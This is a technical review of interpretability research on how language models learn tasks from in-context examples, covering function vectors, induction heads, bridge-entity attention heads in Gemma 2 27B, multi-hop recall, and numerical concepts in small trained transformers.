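$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the chosen set of heads and $v_t$ is the function vector. For Llama 2 70B, the set contains 100 of the model's 5,120 heads. They added each vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network and averaged accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and French translation.

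| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only the queries that each model answers correctly when it sees ten intact examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. Adding the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream at the same depth gave 9.5% without examples, so the ten heads provided a much more effective signal than the full stream that contains their outputs. On 34 further tasks, the vectors scored somewhat lower, at 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

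The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J continued with tulips and windmills, but with the capitals vector added, it continued with Amsterdam. However, the vectors change with the format of the prompts they come from.

A function vector seems to do more than list likely answers, though how much more depends on the task. Passing the vector for plurals through the model's final matrix does give plural nouns. To test whether such a list explains the vector's effect, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that reproduced only the 100 highest-scoring tokens. With these, accuracy without examples dropped from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms, but only from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals, so a list of capitals accounts for a good part of what the capitals vector does. The effect of function vectors also falls sharply when they are added at late layers,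 which suggests that later layers have to process them.

Some function vectors can be added and subtracted. Given a list of countries, a model might copy the first one, copy the last one, or name the capital of the first. Todd and colleagues combined the vectors for these three tasks to get "name the capital of the last":

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{first, capital}} + v_{\text{last, copy}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

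In GPT-J, the combined vector was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% for the model with ten examples of the task. The choice of item and the operation applied to it therefore seem to be at least partly disentangled here. A vector built the same way for antonyms was right only 7% of the time, compared with 25% for the model with examples.

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) applied the method to OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, which take images as well as text. Vectors from the top ten heads, for relations such as "above" and "holding", improved accuracy on prompts without examples. But these models are poor at the task without the vectors. With four examples, OpenFlamingo named the right object in only 9.7% of the artificial images.

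### Removing each kind of head

By 2024 researchers had two explanations of in-context learning, each based on different attention heads. Yin and Steinhardt compared them in twelve models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

They gave every head two scores. For the induction score they fed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and added up the attention that the head paid, from each repeated token $r'_i$, to the token that had followed it the first time:

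$$S_I(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Dividing by the head's total attention puts the induction score between 0 and 1. A head's function-vector score is its causal indirect effect, averaged over tasks with ten examples per prompt. Yin and Steinhardt counted the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads, which comes to 20 of each in Pythia 6.9B.

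In seven of the twelve models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head ranks at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. This correlation can mislead an ablation study. If a head ranks 5th for induction and 12th for its function-vector score, an experimenter who removes the top 20 induction heads also removes this one, and may attribute the damage to losing induction when it came from losing part of the function vector.

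Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated "with exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they skipped any in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of all heads. They scored heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 others, with 100 prompts per task.

Without exclusion, removing either kind of head reduced accuracy, but removing function-vector heads reduced it more. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. The gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, removing either kind had a similar effect, which is one reason studies of small models pointed to induction.

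The other reason is the choice of measure. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations on 10,000 ordinary texts and recorded the token-loss difference, as Olsson and colleagues had. By this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although less so as models grew. Olsson and colleagues' finding still holds, but it concerns how much a long context helps prediction in general, and repeated names and phrases make up a large part of that.

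The comparison does favour function-vector heads in one respect. Yin and Steinhardt both selected and tested these heads by their effect on answers to tasks with examples, but they selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing guards against heads that happen to suit a particular task, but it doesn't remove this asymmetry. The function-vector score is also an inconsistent guide, since it was very low in Llama 2 7B and showed no clear trend with model size, even though the ablation results did. The heads that matter also don't all work in the same direction. Wang's paper on two populations of function-vector heads separates "writers" from "cancellers" that oppose the correct label.

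### Do function-vector heads grow out of induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads shifted from high induction scores to high function-vector scores during training, and none shifted in the opposite direction.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that a head learns to copy by induction, and training then replaces copying with the more effective function-vector mechanism. The second is that these heads do both jobs at once, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They prefer the first because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts accuracy, which is hard to explain if the combination is what matters. They also note that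 some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which the first conjecture doesn't explain.

If induction is a necessary stepping stone, a model that never learns to copy well should not develop function-vector heads. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained such a model using Pythia's setup at 1 billion parameters. They left out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens, which excluded 31.7% of the training text. The model was 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on repetition, at least over the first 5,000 steps.

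On 34 tasks in which the model has to produce an answer instead of picking one out of the input, the altered model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some of the ordinary model's correct answers appeared among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those, the altered model was ahead, at 22.1% against 15.1%. It also developed function-vector heads that still mattered for these tasks, so strong copying is not a prerequisite for function vectors. However, the altered model kept some weak induction heads, so a weaker version of the stepping-stone conjecture remains possible.

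The experiment also supports Yin and Steinhardt's argument about measurement. The token-loss difference got worse as the altered model trained, even though the model learned to perform tasks from examples about as early as the ordinary model did.

### Recognising the possible answers and choosing one

"Carrying the task" could mean two things in a classification prompt. If the examples label film reviews "positive" or "negative", the model has to restrict its answer to those two words and pick the right one for the new review. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) calls these task recognition and task learning, following earlier work by Pan and colleagues, and argues that different heads perform the two functions.

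Their scores use the vectors in the model's final matrix. Each token $y$ has a vector $w_y$ there, and a head with output $a$ contributes $a^{\top} w_y$ directly to that token's logit. The label vectors span a small subspace. With $P$ for the projection onto it, $y^*$ for the right label and $y'$ for each wrong one, the scores are

$$\text{TR}(a) = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad \text{TL}(a) = \frac{\text{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a^{\top}(w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

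The task-recognition score (TR) measures how much of the output lies in the subspace of labels. The task-learning score (TL) measures how far that part points towards the right label and away from the others.

In a simple example, the stream has three dimensions, "positive" has the vector (1, 0, 0), "negative" has (0, 1, 0), and the review is positive. A head that outputs (3, 3, 1) has a task-recognition score of 4.2, the length of (3, 3, 0), and a task-learning score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head that outputs (1, −1, 2) has a task-recognition score of 1.4, but its task-learning score is 2/1.4, or about 1.4, the highest possible here. Adding the first output moves the stream towards the plane of the two labels, while adding the second rotates it within that plane, towards "positive". The task-learning score has the weakness that it ignores size, so an output of (0.01,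 −0.01, 2) would also score 1.4, though it would barely affect the answer.

Yang, Cho and Inoue tested the split between task-recognition and task-learning heads on seven classification datasets, with eight examples per prompt, mainly in Llama 3 8B. They ablated the top 3% of heads of each kind and measured accuracy and the share of answers that were labels, whether right or wrong. Without the task-recognition heads, that share fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, which also limited accuracy to about 20%. Without the task-learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30% but the share of answers that were labels fell by only about 10%, so the model usually still chose a label, but more often the wrong one.

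Yang, Cho and Inoue then scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that there was no text-to-label mapping to learn. Removing task-learning heads now made almost no difference, while removing task-recognition heads hurt performance as much as before. When they instead replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing task-recognition heads had little effect. They take both results as support for two independent functions. The second result also suggests that task-recognition heads may be partly specific to the original label words, because if they recognised whatever labels a prompt contained, removing them should hurt performance with new labels too.

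Adding the outputs of task-recognition heads to a prompt without examples restored accuracy on classification, while adding those of task-learning heads helped much less. Yang, Cho and Inoue found the reverse for writing short film reviews with a given sentiment, a task with no fixed list of answers.

Induction heads are closely related to task-recognition heads in this work. The top 10% of induction heads rank, on average, at about the top 20% for task recognition but only the top 50% for task learning, and removing them greatly reduces accuracy. Two differences between the experiments could explain the apparent contradiction with Yin and Steinhardt. Yang, Cho and Inoue did not exclude heads that belong to more than one group. Their classification prompts also usually include the right label among the examples, so copying helps, whereas Yin and Steinhardt chose prompts that do not contain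 the answer.

### How examples add up to a function vector

A function vector in Todd and colleagues' sense is an average over many prompts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, asked how a model assembles one from the examples in a single prompt, mostly using Gemma 2 2B. They summed the outputs of the function-vector heads at the last token of each prompt. Then they restricted attention so that the last token could read only the query and one example, and summed the outputs again. This gave one vector $v_i$ for each example, and they fitted weights $w_i$ so that

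$$v_{\text{prompt}} \approx w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

The weights depend on an example's place in the prompt and stay the same across a batch of prompts. With three, five or ten examples, the weighted sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the true vector and explained at least 87.5% of its variance. Vectors from examples of the same task are presumably alike, which makes a good fit easier to get. But in a causal test, adding the sum to prompts without examples recovered most of the accuracy that the true vector gave.

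Attention determines how much each example counts. In ordinary prompts, the heads attend more to recent examples. To test whether content matters too, Wang and colleagues used prompts with two ambiguous examples for every informative one. In a past-tense task, "cut, cut" is ambiguous because it could mean either "give the past tense" or "repeat the word", while "go, went" is informative because it fits only the first. The heads attended more to the informative examples.

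An attention head weights earlier positions by comparing a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier one. When Wang and colleagues replaced the keys of ambiguous examples with keys from informative ones, the preference disappeared. The preference is therefore already present in each example's key before the examples interact.

The heads' preference for informative examples becomes much stronger when the examples interact. Normally each example can attend to the ones before it. Wang and colleagues blocked this in a past-tense task where three of ten examples were informative. With the block, the informative examples received 32% of the heads' attention to examples, barely more than an even share. Without it, they received 61%. In ordinary prompts, where every example is informative, the interaction instead spread attention more evenly and reduced the bias towards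 recent examples.

Reading earlier examples could improve the function vector in two ways. It could change where the heads attend, or it could change the value vectors, which hold the information they copy. Wang and colleagues switched each on and off separately and measured the accuracy $F$ that the resulting function vector produced. With 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", attention's share of the improvement is

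$$\phi_{\text{attention}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\right]$$

where the first argument is attention and the second is the values. Suppose accuracy is 40% with both off, 60% with only attention on, 45% with only the values on, and 70% with both. Attention's share is then half of 20 plus half of 25, or 22.5 points, and the other 7.5 points belong to the values. Across the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, attention's share was usually larger and more consistently positive. Changes to the values sometimes made the vector worse.

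This arrangement loosely resembles the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, in which examples that distinguish between candidate concepts shift the probabilities and ambiguous ones barely change them. It differs in that attention weights add up to a fixed total, so a head averages over what it reads, while Bayesian evidence accumulates as examples are added.

### A signal for the task without the country

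The capitals vector can make GPT-J write "Amsterdam" after "Netherlands". Because the vector is an average over prompts about many countries, it cannot have supplied the Netherlands. The country was already in the residual stream, and later layers combined it with the vector. Todd and colleagues describe the vector as triggering a procedure that the model carries out elsewhere.

The country is written out in that prompt but not in the Oshawa prompt. There, a vector that signals "give the capital of this city's country" would work equally well whether later layers identified Canada first or followed a direct link to Ottawa. Removing the function-vector heads doesn't distinguish the two routes either, because the model would lose the instruction and fail on both. A head that wrote "Canada" is also unlikely to be among them, since the causal indirect effect obscures whatever varies between prompts.

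Task-learning heads seem closer to the bridge entity, because they attend to the query and their output depends on it. But in sentiment classification the variable to infer is the label itself, so a head that contributes "positive" could be carrying the concept or just the answer. Both scores also measure only what a head writes along the directions of the answer words. A middle-layer head that wrote "Canada" in other directions, for later layers to use, would have a task-recognition score near zero.

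## The view that a few attention heads infer the hidden concept

If function-vector heads supply only "name the capital", the country has to come from somewhere else. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Hong and colleagues argue that a few attention heads supply it. Their evidence comes mainly from Gemma 2 27B, along with some numerical tasks in small transformers. In Gemma, they found heads that appear to write the query's country at the end of the prompt, whether the prompt calls for a capital or a calling code, and other heads that signal which of the two to give.

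### The geography puzzles

Hong and colleagues built six tasks from data on more than 40 countries. The inputs are cities, universities or famous landmarks, with at least ten of each per country, and the outputs are capitals or telephone calling codes. They generated the raw data with ChatGPT and cleaned it by hand. For instance, they deleted place names that ChatGPT had added to some landmarks, because naming a city would make a landmark prompt partly a city prompt. They could not do this for universities whose names contain the place, such as the University of California, Berkeley.

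Gemma 2 27B needs more examples for these puzzles than for one-step tasks such as naming a given country's capital, but it reaches high accuracy with 20. It could do so by either route from Oshawa to Ottawa, so Hong and colleagues used patching to distinguish between them.

### Moving a country between tasks

Suppose one prompt pairs cities with their countries' capitals and ends in "Birmingham", so the answer is London. Another pairs universities with their countries' calling codes and ends in "EPFL", a Swiss university, so the answer is 41. If we copy an attention head's output from the EPFL run into the Birmingham run, the change in the model's answer depends on what information that output carries.

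| What the head's output carries | Answer the patch should favour |
|---|---|
| The country, Switzerland | Bern |
| The finished answer | 41 |
| A request for a calling code | 44, Britain's code |

Hong and colleagues therefore use the logit-difference variation to compare London with Bern, the "type-corrected" version of the source prompt's answer.

The researchers patched attention heads at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. They patched two heads at a time because heads in Gemma 2 27B share some of their weights in pairs. This tended to have stronger effects than patching one.

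A few pairs of heads had strong effects. The strongest came from heads 30 and 31 of layer 24, just past the middle of the model's 46 layers. When Hong and colleagues patched this pair from university-to-code prompts into city-to-capital prompts, the corrected answer entered the model's top ten in at least 73% of cases and came first in more than 40%. Without the patch, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands, so patching made the corrected answer more likely rather than only making the original answer less likely.

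Hong and colleagues ran ten more transfers between other tasks, each on at least 100 prompts, and got similar results. In most of them, they also patched heads 22 and 23 of layer 35. The table compares the main experiment with four of these transfers.

| Source prompts | Receiving prompts | Heads patched | Corrected answer in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| University to code | City to capital | Layer 24 pair | At least 73% |
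| University to code | Landmark to capital | Layer 24 pair | About 69% |
| City to code | Landmark to capital | Layer 24 pair | About 66% |
| City to code | University to capital | Both pairs | About 64% |
| Landmark to code | University to capital | Both pairs | About 59% |

In the other direction, patching both pairs from city-to-capital prompts into university-to-code prompts put the right calling code first about 60% of the time. This test is probably easier, since there are fewer plausible calling codes than capitals.

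The corrected answer often failed to come first, which suggests that other components still carried the original country. Consistent with this, Hong and colleagues found that multiplying the patched output by a constant improved some transfers, and a factor of about 2 typically worked best. For example, if the patched heads contribute 3 units of evidence for Switzerland and the rest of the model contributes 4 for Britain, the model answers London. Doubling the patched output changes the balance to 6 to 4, so the model answers Bern. Larger factors could make the results worse. In one transfer, the corrected answer came first about 50% of the time at a factor of 2 but only slightly over 40% at a factor of 4. The unscaled results are better evidence of what the heads normally do, because the model may never produce such large outputs without scaling.

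### What the layer 24 heads carry

These transfers are hard to explain if the heads link each university directly to its answer. In the EPFL prompt, such a head would write 41, and copying that output into another prompt would not produce Bern. But a head could write several facts about EPFL, including both 41 and Bern, and later layers could select between them.

Hong and colleagues considered a similar objection, that the patch might inject a ready-made "Bern". They found that the model gives negligible probability to answers of the wrong type, such as Beijing when the prompt asks for China's calling code. This makes it less likely that the model had already computed Bern as an alternative answer. However, the final probability is weak evidence about what a head wrote some 20 layers earlier, because later layers could have suppressed it. In any case, if the heads write the same set of facts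 for every Swiss university, city and landmark, that set represents Switzerland in a useful sense.

Another possibility is that the heads copy the name "EPFL" and later layers link that name directly to Bern. To see what the layer 24 pair's output depends on, Hong and colleagues took 120 prompts about Italy and Spain, ten for each combination of task and country, and computed the cosine similarity between every two outputs. Outputs were similar only when the prompts shared a country, regardless of the types of input and output. If the heads mainly copied names, the outputs for an Italian university and an Italian landmark should have differed much more.

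Italian names also share a language, so the map for Italy and Spain cannot fully separate country from language. Comparing Spain with Mexico, which share a language, would be a stricter test. The patching results do suggest country rather than language, because knowing only that a name is in Spanish would not be enough to choose Madrid over Mexico City.

Hong and colleagues' patches show that information about the country passes through these heads on its way to the end of the prompt. They don't show that the heads work out the country, though the name "bridge-resolving" heads suggests it. Earlier layers might already have linked EPFL to Switzerland at EPFL's position in the prompt, in which case the heads would only copy the result. *Hopping Too Late* (2024), which studies questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", distinguishes the last token of the description ("Imagine")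 from the last token of the prompt ("is"). Hong and colleagues patched only the last token of the prompt, so we know where the country becomes available for the answer but not where the model first identifies it.

### From the country to the answer

Hong and colleagues looked for the heads that signal which type of answer to give, using two prompts with identical landmarks, one listing capitals and the other calling codes. They patched pairs of heads from one prompt into the other. The six pairs with the largest effects scored between 5.9% and 18.8%, on a scale where 100% would make the two answers equally likely. The outputs of these "output-concept" heads differed between capitals and calling codes but barely depended on the country or the type of input.

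As a control, the researchers shuffled the answers among the examples, so that a prompt still called for a capital but no longer showed which one. The heads' outputs stayed close to those on intact prompts. These heads therefore seem to encode the type of answer but little about how inputs map to answers, which makes them similar to the task-recognition heads of Yang, Cho and Inoue. Todd and colleagues' causal indirect effect would probably not identify them.

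Hong and colleagues say that the model first infers the country and deeper heads then turn it into the answer. Five of the six pairs are in layers 36 to 45, which fits this account, but the pair with the second-highest score is in layer 23, just before the main country-carrying pair. A head whose output hardly varies with the country is also unlikely to produce "Ottawa". Some component has to combine "Canada" with "capital", and these experiments don't identify it.

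MLP blocks are natural candidates for combining the country with the type of answer, since they can transform what the heads have written. The highest-scoring blocks at the last token are in layers 25 to 33, soon after information about the country reaches that token. However, patching them had weaker effects than patching the heads, and their outputs mostly reflected the type of answer. The combination might occupy only a small part of one block's output, or it might be spread across several blocks. The evidence for a modular circuit is therefore stronger for the two inputs than for the step that combines them.

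### More examples, a smaller model and other facts

Patching the layer 24 pair had little effect when each prompt contained only two examples. Hong and colleagues report that the corrected answer ranked in the top ten in at least 70% of cases with 20 examples, but only in about the top 1,000 in 70% of cases with two. Yet even with two examples, the pair's outputs differed noticeably by country, and the similarity between outputs for different countries fell towards 0.2 as examples were added.

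Hong and colleagues take this to mean that the model represents the country early on but cannot yet use it. That is plausible, since two examples may not establish that the answer should be a capital, and patching in Switzerland cannot produce Bern unless they do. But the country signal is also weaker with two examples. Patching from a two-example prompt into a 20-example prompt would help separate these causes.

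The smaller Gemma 2 2B was much less accurate on the same puzzles, even with 20 examples.

| Input | Accuracy for capitals | Accuracy for calling codes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 71.7% | 47.5% |
| University | 25.8% | 57.5% |
| Landmark | 66.7% | 23.3% |

A few pairs of heads, led by one in layer 15 and one in layer 22, again moved the model towards the type-corrected answer. Their effects were much weaker than in the 27B model, and their outputs separated Italy from Spain less cleanly. Hong and colleagues conjecture that larger models have more specialised components, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

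Gemma 2 2B's accuracies are a little surprising because universities are the hardest inputs for capitals but the easiest for calling codes. If the model found the country first and then used the same lookup for every input, the hardest inputs should be the same for both tasks. Perhaps universities are harder for capitals because the examples are ambiguous, since "University of Tokyo, Tokyo" could mean "name the capital" or "name the city where the university is". Calling codes don't have this ambiguity. The reversal is therefore not strong evidence against a two-step route, though such a route doesn't explain it either.

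Hong and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 27B on 36 well-known companies, with the company as the bridge entity. Given 16 examples, the model correctly matched products to the company's founder 73.5% of the time, products to the headquarters city 80.7% of the time, and founders to the headquarters city 88.6% of the time. They suspect that the facts are harder to connect partly because texts often mention a product, such as Gatorade, without its company, PepsiCo.

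Six pairs of heads, 0.8% of the model's total, had the strongest effects on these puzzles, including the pairs in layers 24 and 35 from the geography puzzles. Patching all six pairs at once also transferred the bridge entity between tasks, though somewhat less reliably than in the geography puzzles, and the individual heads separated companies less clearly than countries. The overlap suggests that these heads are not specific to geography. They may carry whatever entity connects the query to the answer, or they may retrieve information about the query more generally.

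### Earlier evidence from questions in words

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, had already looked for two-step recall in LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their prompts contain no examples and state the question in words, as in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They tested 45,595 such prompts, covering 52 combinations of relations.

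For the first step, they measured how strongly the model recalls Stevie Wonder at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". They took the residual stream $x^l$ after layer $l$ at that position and converted it into word probabilities as if no layers remained:

$$\text{EntRec}^l = \log \text{softmax}\left(\text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U\right)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

where $W_U$ is the model's final matrix and the subscript selects the first token of the name. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of", and counted how often the original phrase gave the higher score.

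For the second step, they made a tiny change to $x^l$ in the direction that raises this recall score. If the model uses what it recalls, its prediction should move closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured closeness with a consistency score:

$$\text{CnstScore} = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2)$$

Here $p_2$ and $p_1$ are the model's predicted probabilities for the two-step and one-step prompts, and $H$ is cross-entropy, which is lower when two distributions agree. The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer; chance is 50% for all three.

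| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, song changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First step, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second step | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Only the first step became more frequent with model size. In the 7B model, up to 46% of prompts passed both tests when the researchers changed the song, compared with 25% by chance. This is close to what we would expect if the two steps were unrelated, which is about 0.71 × 0.64, or 45%. The calculation is approximate because the best layer differs between tests, but it suggests that passing the first test did not make a prompt more likely to pass the second.

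The evidence for the first step has a weakness too. When the researchers changed the song, the 7B model's result peaked at the last layer, whose output no other token position can read. The recall score there is the log-probability that "Stevie" comes next, and writers often give a singer's name right after such a phrase. The patching experiments in Gemma 2 27B avoid this problem because they measure the effect on the final answer.

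In the LLaMA 2 experiments, prompts passed unusually often when a country linked the two facts. When the researchers changed the anthem in questions about the president of the country with a given anthem, 92% to 100% of prompts passed the first test and 82% to 89% passed the second. Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage in their later paper on shortcuts. They excluded questions that a model could guess, then counted how often models answered a two-step question when they knew both facts. The best models succeeded over 80% of the time when a country linked the facts, but only around 5% when a year did. Hong and colleagues' geography puzzles are therefore close to the most favourable case.

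*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) hypothesises that the second step often fails because the model has to use the bridge entity as both the output of one lookup and the input to another. A vector that is good for producing the word "Canada" may be a poor starting point for finding Canada's capital. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that later studies, including *Hopping Too Late*, found that higher layers often fail to use the bridge entity even when the model has retrieved it.

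The transfers in Gemma 2 27B are evidence that this model can take the second step for countries. The layers after the patch turned the same kind of signal into a capital in some prompts and a calling code in others. The 20 examples may help, because they repeatedly show the model what to do with the country.

### Evidence from removing heads

Hong and colleagues did not remove the heads they found, so their results do not show whether the model needs them. They explain in their appendix that they avoided simple ablation because it tends to pick out low-level components unrelated to the concept. That is a good reason not to use ablation to search for heads, but it does not apply to testing heads that patching has already found. If the model also gets the country through other heads, as the imperfect transfers suggest, removing the layer 24 pair might reduce accuracy only slightly.

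The experiments on factual puzzles also cover only the two Gemma 2 models. The 2025 abstract ends by claiming evidence for "highly localized structures". The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* more modestly claims that models can disentangle and use latent concepts, and does not mention ablations or other model families.

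In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) did remove heads that track a hidden variable, but on a different kind of task. Their prompts consisted of a few random tokens arranged in recurring blocks. With the tokens a, b and c, for example, the blocks might be "bca" and "cba", repeated in random order. The token after c is a in one block and b in the other, so the model has to track which type of block it is in. The actual prompts used four blocks of eight tokens, each repeated eight times. In a harder version, four-token blocks formed larger blocks that also recurred.

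An ordinary induction head would attend to every token that had followed c. In Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, Saanum and colleagues found induction heads in later layers that are more selective. As the prompt goes on, these heads learn to attend mainly to the tokens that followed c in the right type of block. The researchers suspected that other heads supply the information about the block.

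To find those heads, Saanum and colleagues averaged each head's output over a block and trained a linear probe to predict whether the block was of the same type as the one before it. The probe exceeded 90% accuracy for several heads, after a correction for the fact that neighbouring blocks usually differ. Accuracy was lower for the larger blocks, and the heads that encoded them were always in later layers. The researchers call these context-matching heads. The probe detects only whether two successive blocks match, so high accuracy does not show that a head represents the block's type.

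One such head, in layer 13 of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, attends to the immediately preceding token. Setting its output to zero made an induction head in the next layer lose almost all of its preference for the right type of block, though that head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one earlier in the text. The damage was therefore specific to the hidden context and left basic induction mostly intact.

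Saanum and colleagues then removed every head with a probe accuracy above 85%. The models became much worse at predicting the next token, and their induction heads attended less to the right blocks. Removing the same number of heads chosen at random from those that did not encode the context did much less damage, and almost none in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The results were similar in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen 3 0.6B. The control matched the number of heads but not their layers, and zero ablation can disrupt a model, so part of the gap may have other causes.

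This is the evidence of necessity that the geography experiments lack, but the hidden variable is much easier to infer. A model can tell "bca" from "cba" by checking which token came before c, so matching a few recent tokens may be enough, and it can copy the answer from earlier in the prompt. Getting from Oshawa to Ottawa requires knowledge that the prompt does not contain. Saanum and colleagues are unsure whether context matching could handle puzzles that require working out an abstract relationship from a few examples.

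## The view that numerical concepts lie on simple low-dimensional shapes

Countries have no natural order, so the geography puzzles could show only whether a model's activations differ between countries such as Italy and Spain. Numbers have an order and distances between them, so if the hidden variable is a number, a model could give similar values similar activations, which would form a line or a curve. Moving an activation along it should then change the number by a predictable amount. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* tests this on three tasks, using very small transformers that Hong and colleagues trained from scratch. These models have learned only the task, so they can't use knowledge of the world.

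### Adding an unstated number

The prompt "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," is an example of the add-k task, in which the model must infer an unstated whole number k (here 4) and add it to the last input. Each number is a separate token, and the input doesn't encode that 5 is closer to 6 than to 60, so any ordering in the activations must come from training.

The model resembles GPT-2 but has only two layers, with one attention head in each, and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Hong and colleagues first trained it on two offsets and recorded the output of the layer-2 attention head at the end of 200 prompts for each. Outputs for the same offset were much more alike than outputs for different offsets. They then trained linear probes at four places, from the end of layer 1 to the end of layer 2. The offset became readable at the layer-2 attention head, and the answer in the layer-2 MLP block. This is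 consistent with attention collecting the 4 and the MLP block adding it to the 2.

Probes and similarities cannot show that the model uses the offset, so the argument that the offset has a causal role depends on steering, which depends on how the offsets are arranged.

### Steering along a line

Hong and colleagues define the task vector for an offset as the layer-2 attention output, averaged over 200 prompts with that offset. They trained models on 4, 8 and 16 offsets, spaced three apart (1, 4, 7, 10 and so on), and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the task vectors. PCA finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the vectors vary along them, and gives each direction's share of the total variance. In all three models, more than 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, with the offsets in order from lowest to highest. The result for 16 offsets is the most informative,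 because four vectors can vary in at most three dimensions.

Averaging alone can produce such a line. If the attention head output only the average of the answers in the prompt, then over many prompts that average would be 3 higher for "add 4" than for "add 1". The task vectors could then line up in order even though no single output encoded the offset. The similarity test makes this unlikely, at least for two offsets, because individual outputs clustered by offset even though the answers in "add 1" and "add 4" prompts cover almost the same range.

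The steering test blends the task vectors for the lowest and highest offsets. With offsets 1, 4, 7 and 10, the blend and the offset it should produce are

$$t(\beta) = (1-\beta)\,t_1 + \beta\,t_{10}, \qquad k(\beta) = (1-\beta)\cdot 1 + \beta\cdot 10$$

One third of the way along, $\beta$ is 1/3 and the target offset is 2/3 + 10/3 = 4. If the last input is 20, the model should output 24, rather than the 21 or 30 that the two original vectors would give.

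Steering reaches 24 only if the offsets are roughly evenly spaced on the line, as well as in the right order. If the spacing were logarithmic, the point a third of the way from 1 to 10 would correspond to about 2.2, and the model would probably answer 22.

Hong and colleagues found that the target answer ranked first in a high share of cases and in the top three in about 100%, for every blend they tried and from either end of the line. The top-three figure is lenient, since it also counts a run in which the model ranks 23 first and 24 second. Because 4 is one of the training offsets, success in this example shows that its vector lies where the line predicts, but not that the model could add a number it had never learned to add.

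In a harder version of the task, with 32 offsets spaced one apart, the task vectors formed a small helix instead of a line, and the model's accuracy was only about 90%. Three components explained 96.1% of the variance and two explained 84.5%. Odd and even offsets lay on separate arcs. This may be because offsets such as 16, 17 and 18 would lie very close together on a line, and a separate odd–even signal helps to tell them apart. However, the experiment changed both the number of offsets and the gap between them, so we can't tell which change produced the helix.

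These models have only one head per layer, so they cannot show whether a transformer with many heads would use only a few of them for this task. The finding concerns localisation in one direction out of 128. Testing for localisation in heads would require a separate experiment on a larger model.

### Circles and rectangles

In the second task, the prompt is a series of points on a circle centred on the origin, and the model predicts the next point. The hidden variable is the radius, which lies between 1 and 4. The starting point, step sizes and direction of travel also vary. Hong and colleagues trained models on 16, 32 and 64 radii and computed task vectors for 24 evenly spaced radii. The first two components explained 97.05%, 96.44% and 93.68% of the variance respectively, and the radii lay in order along a smooth curve.

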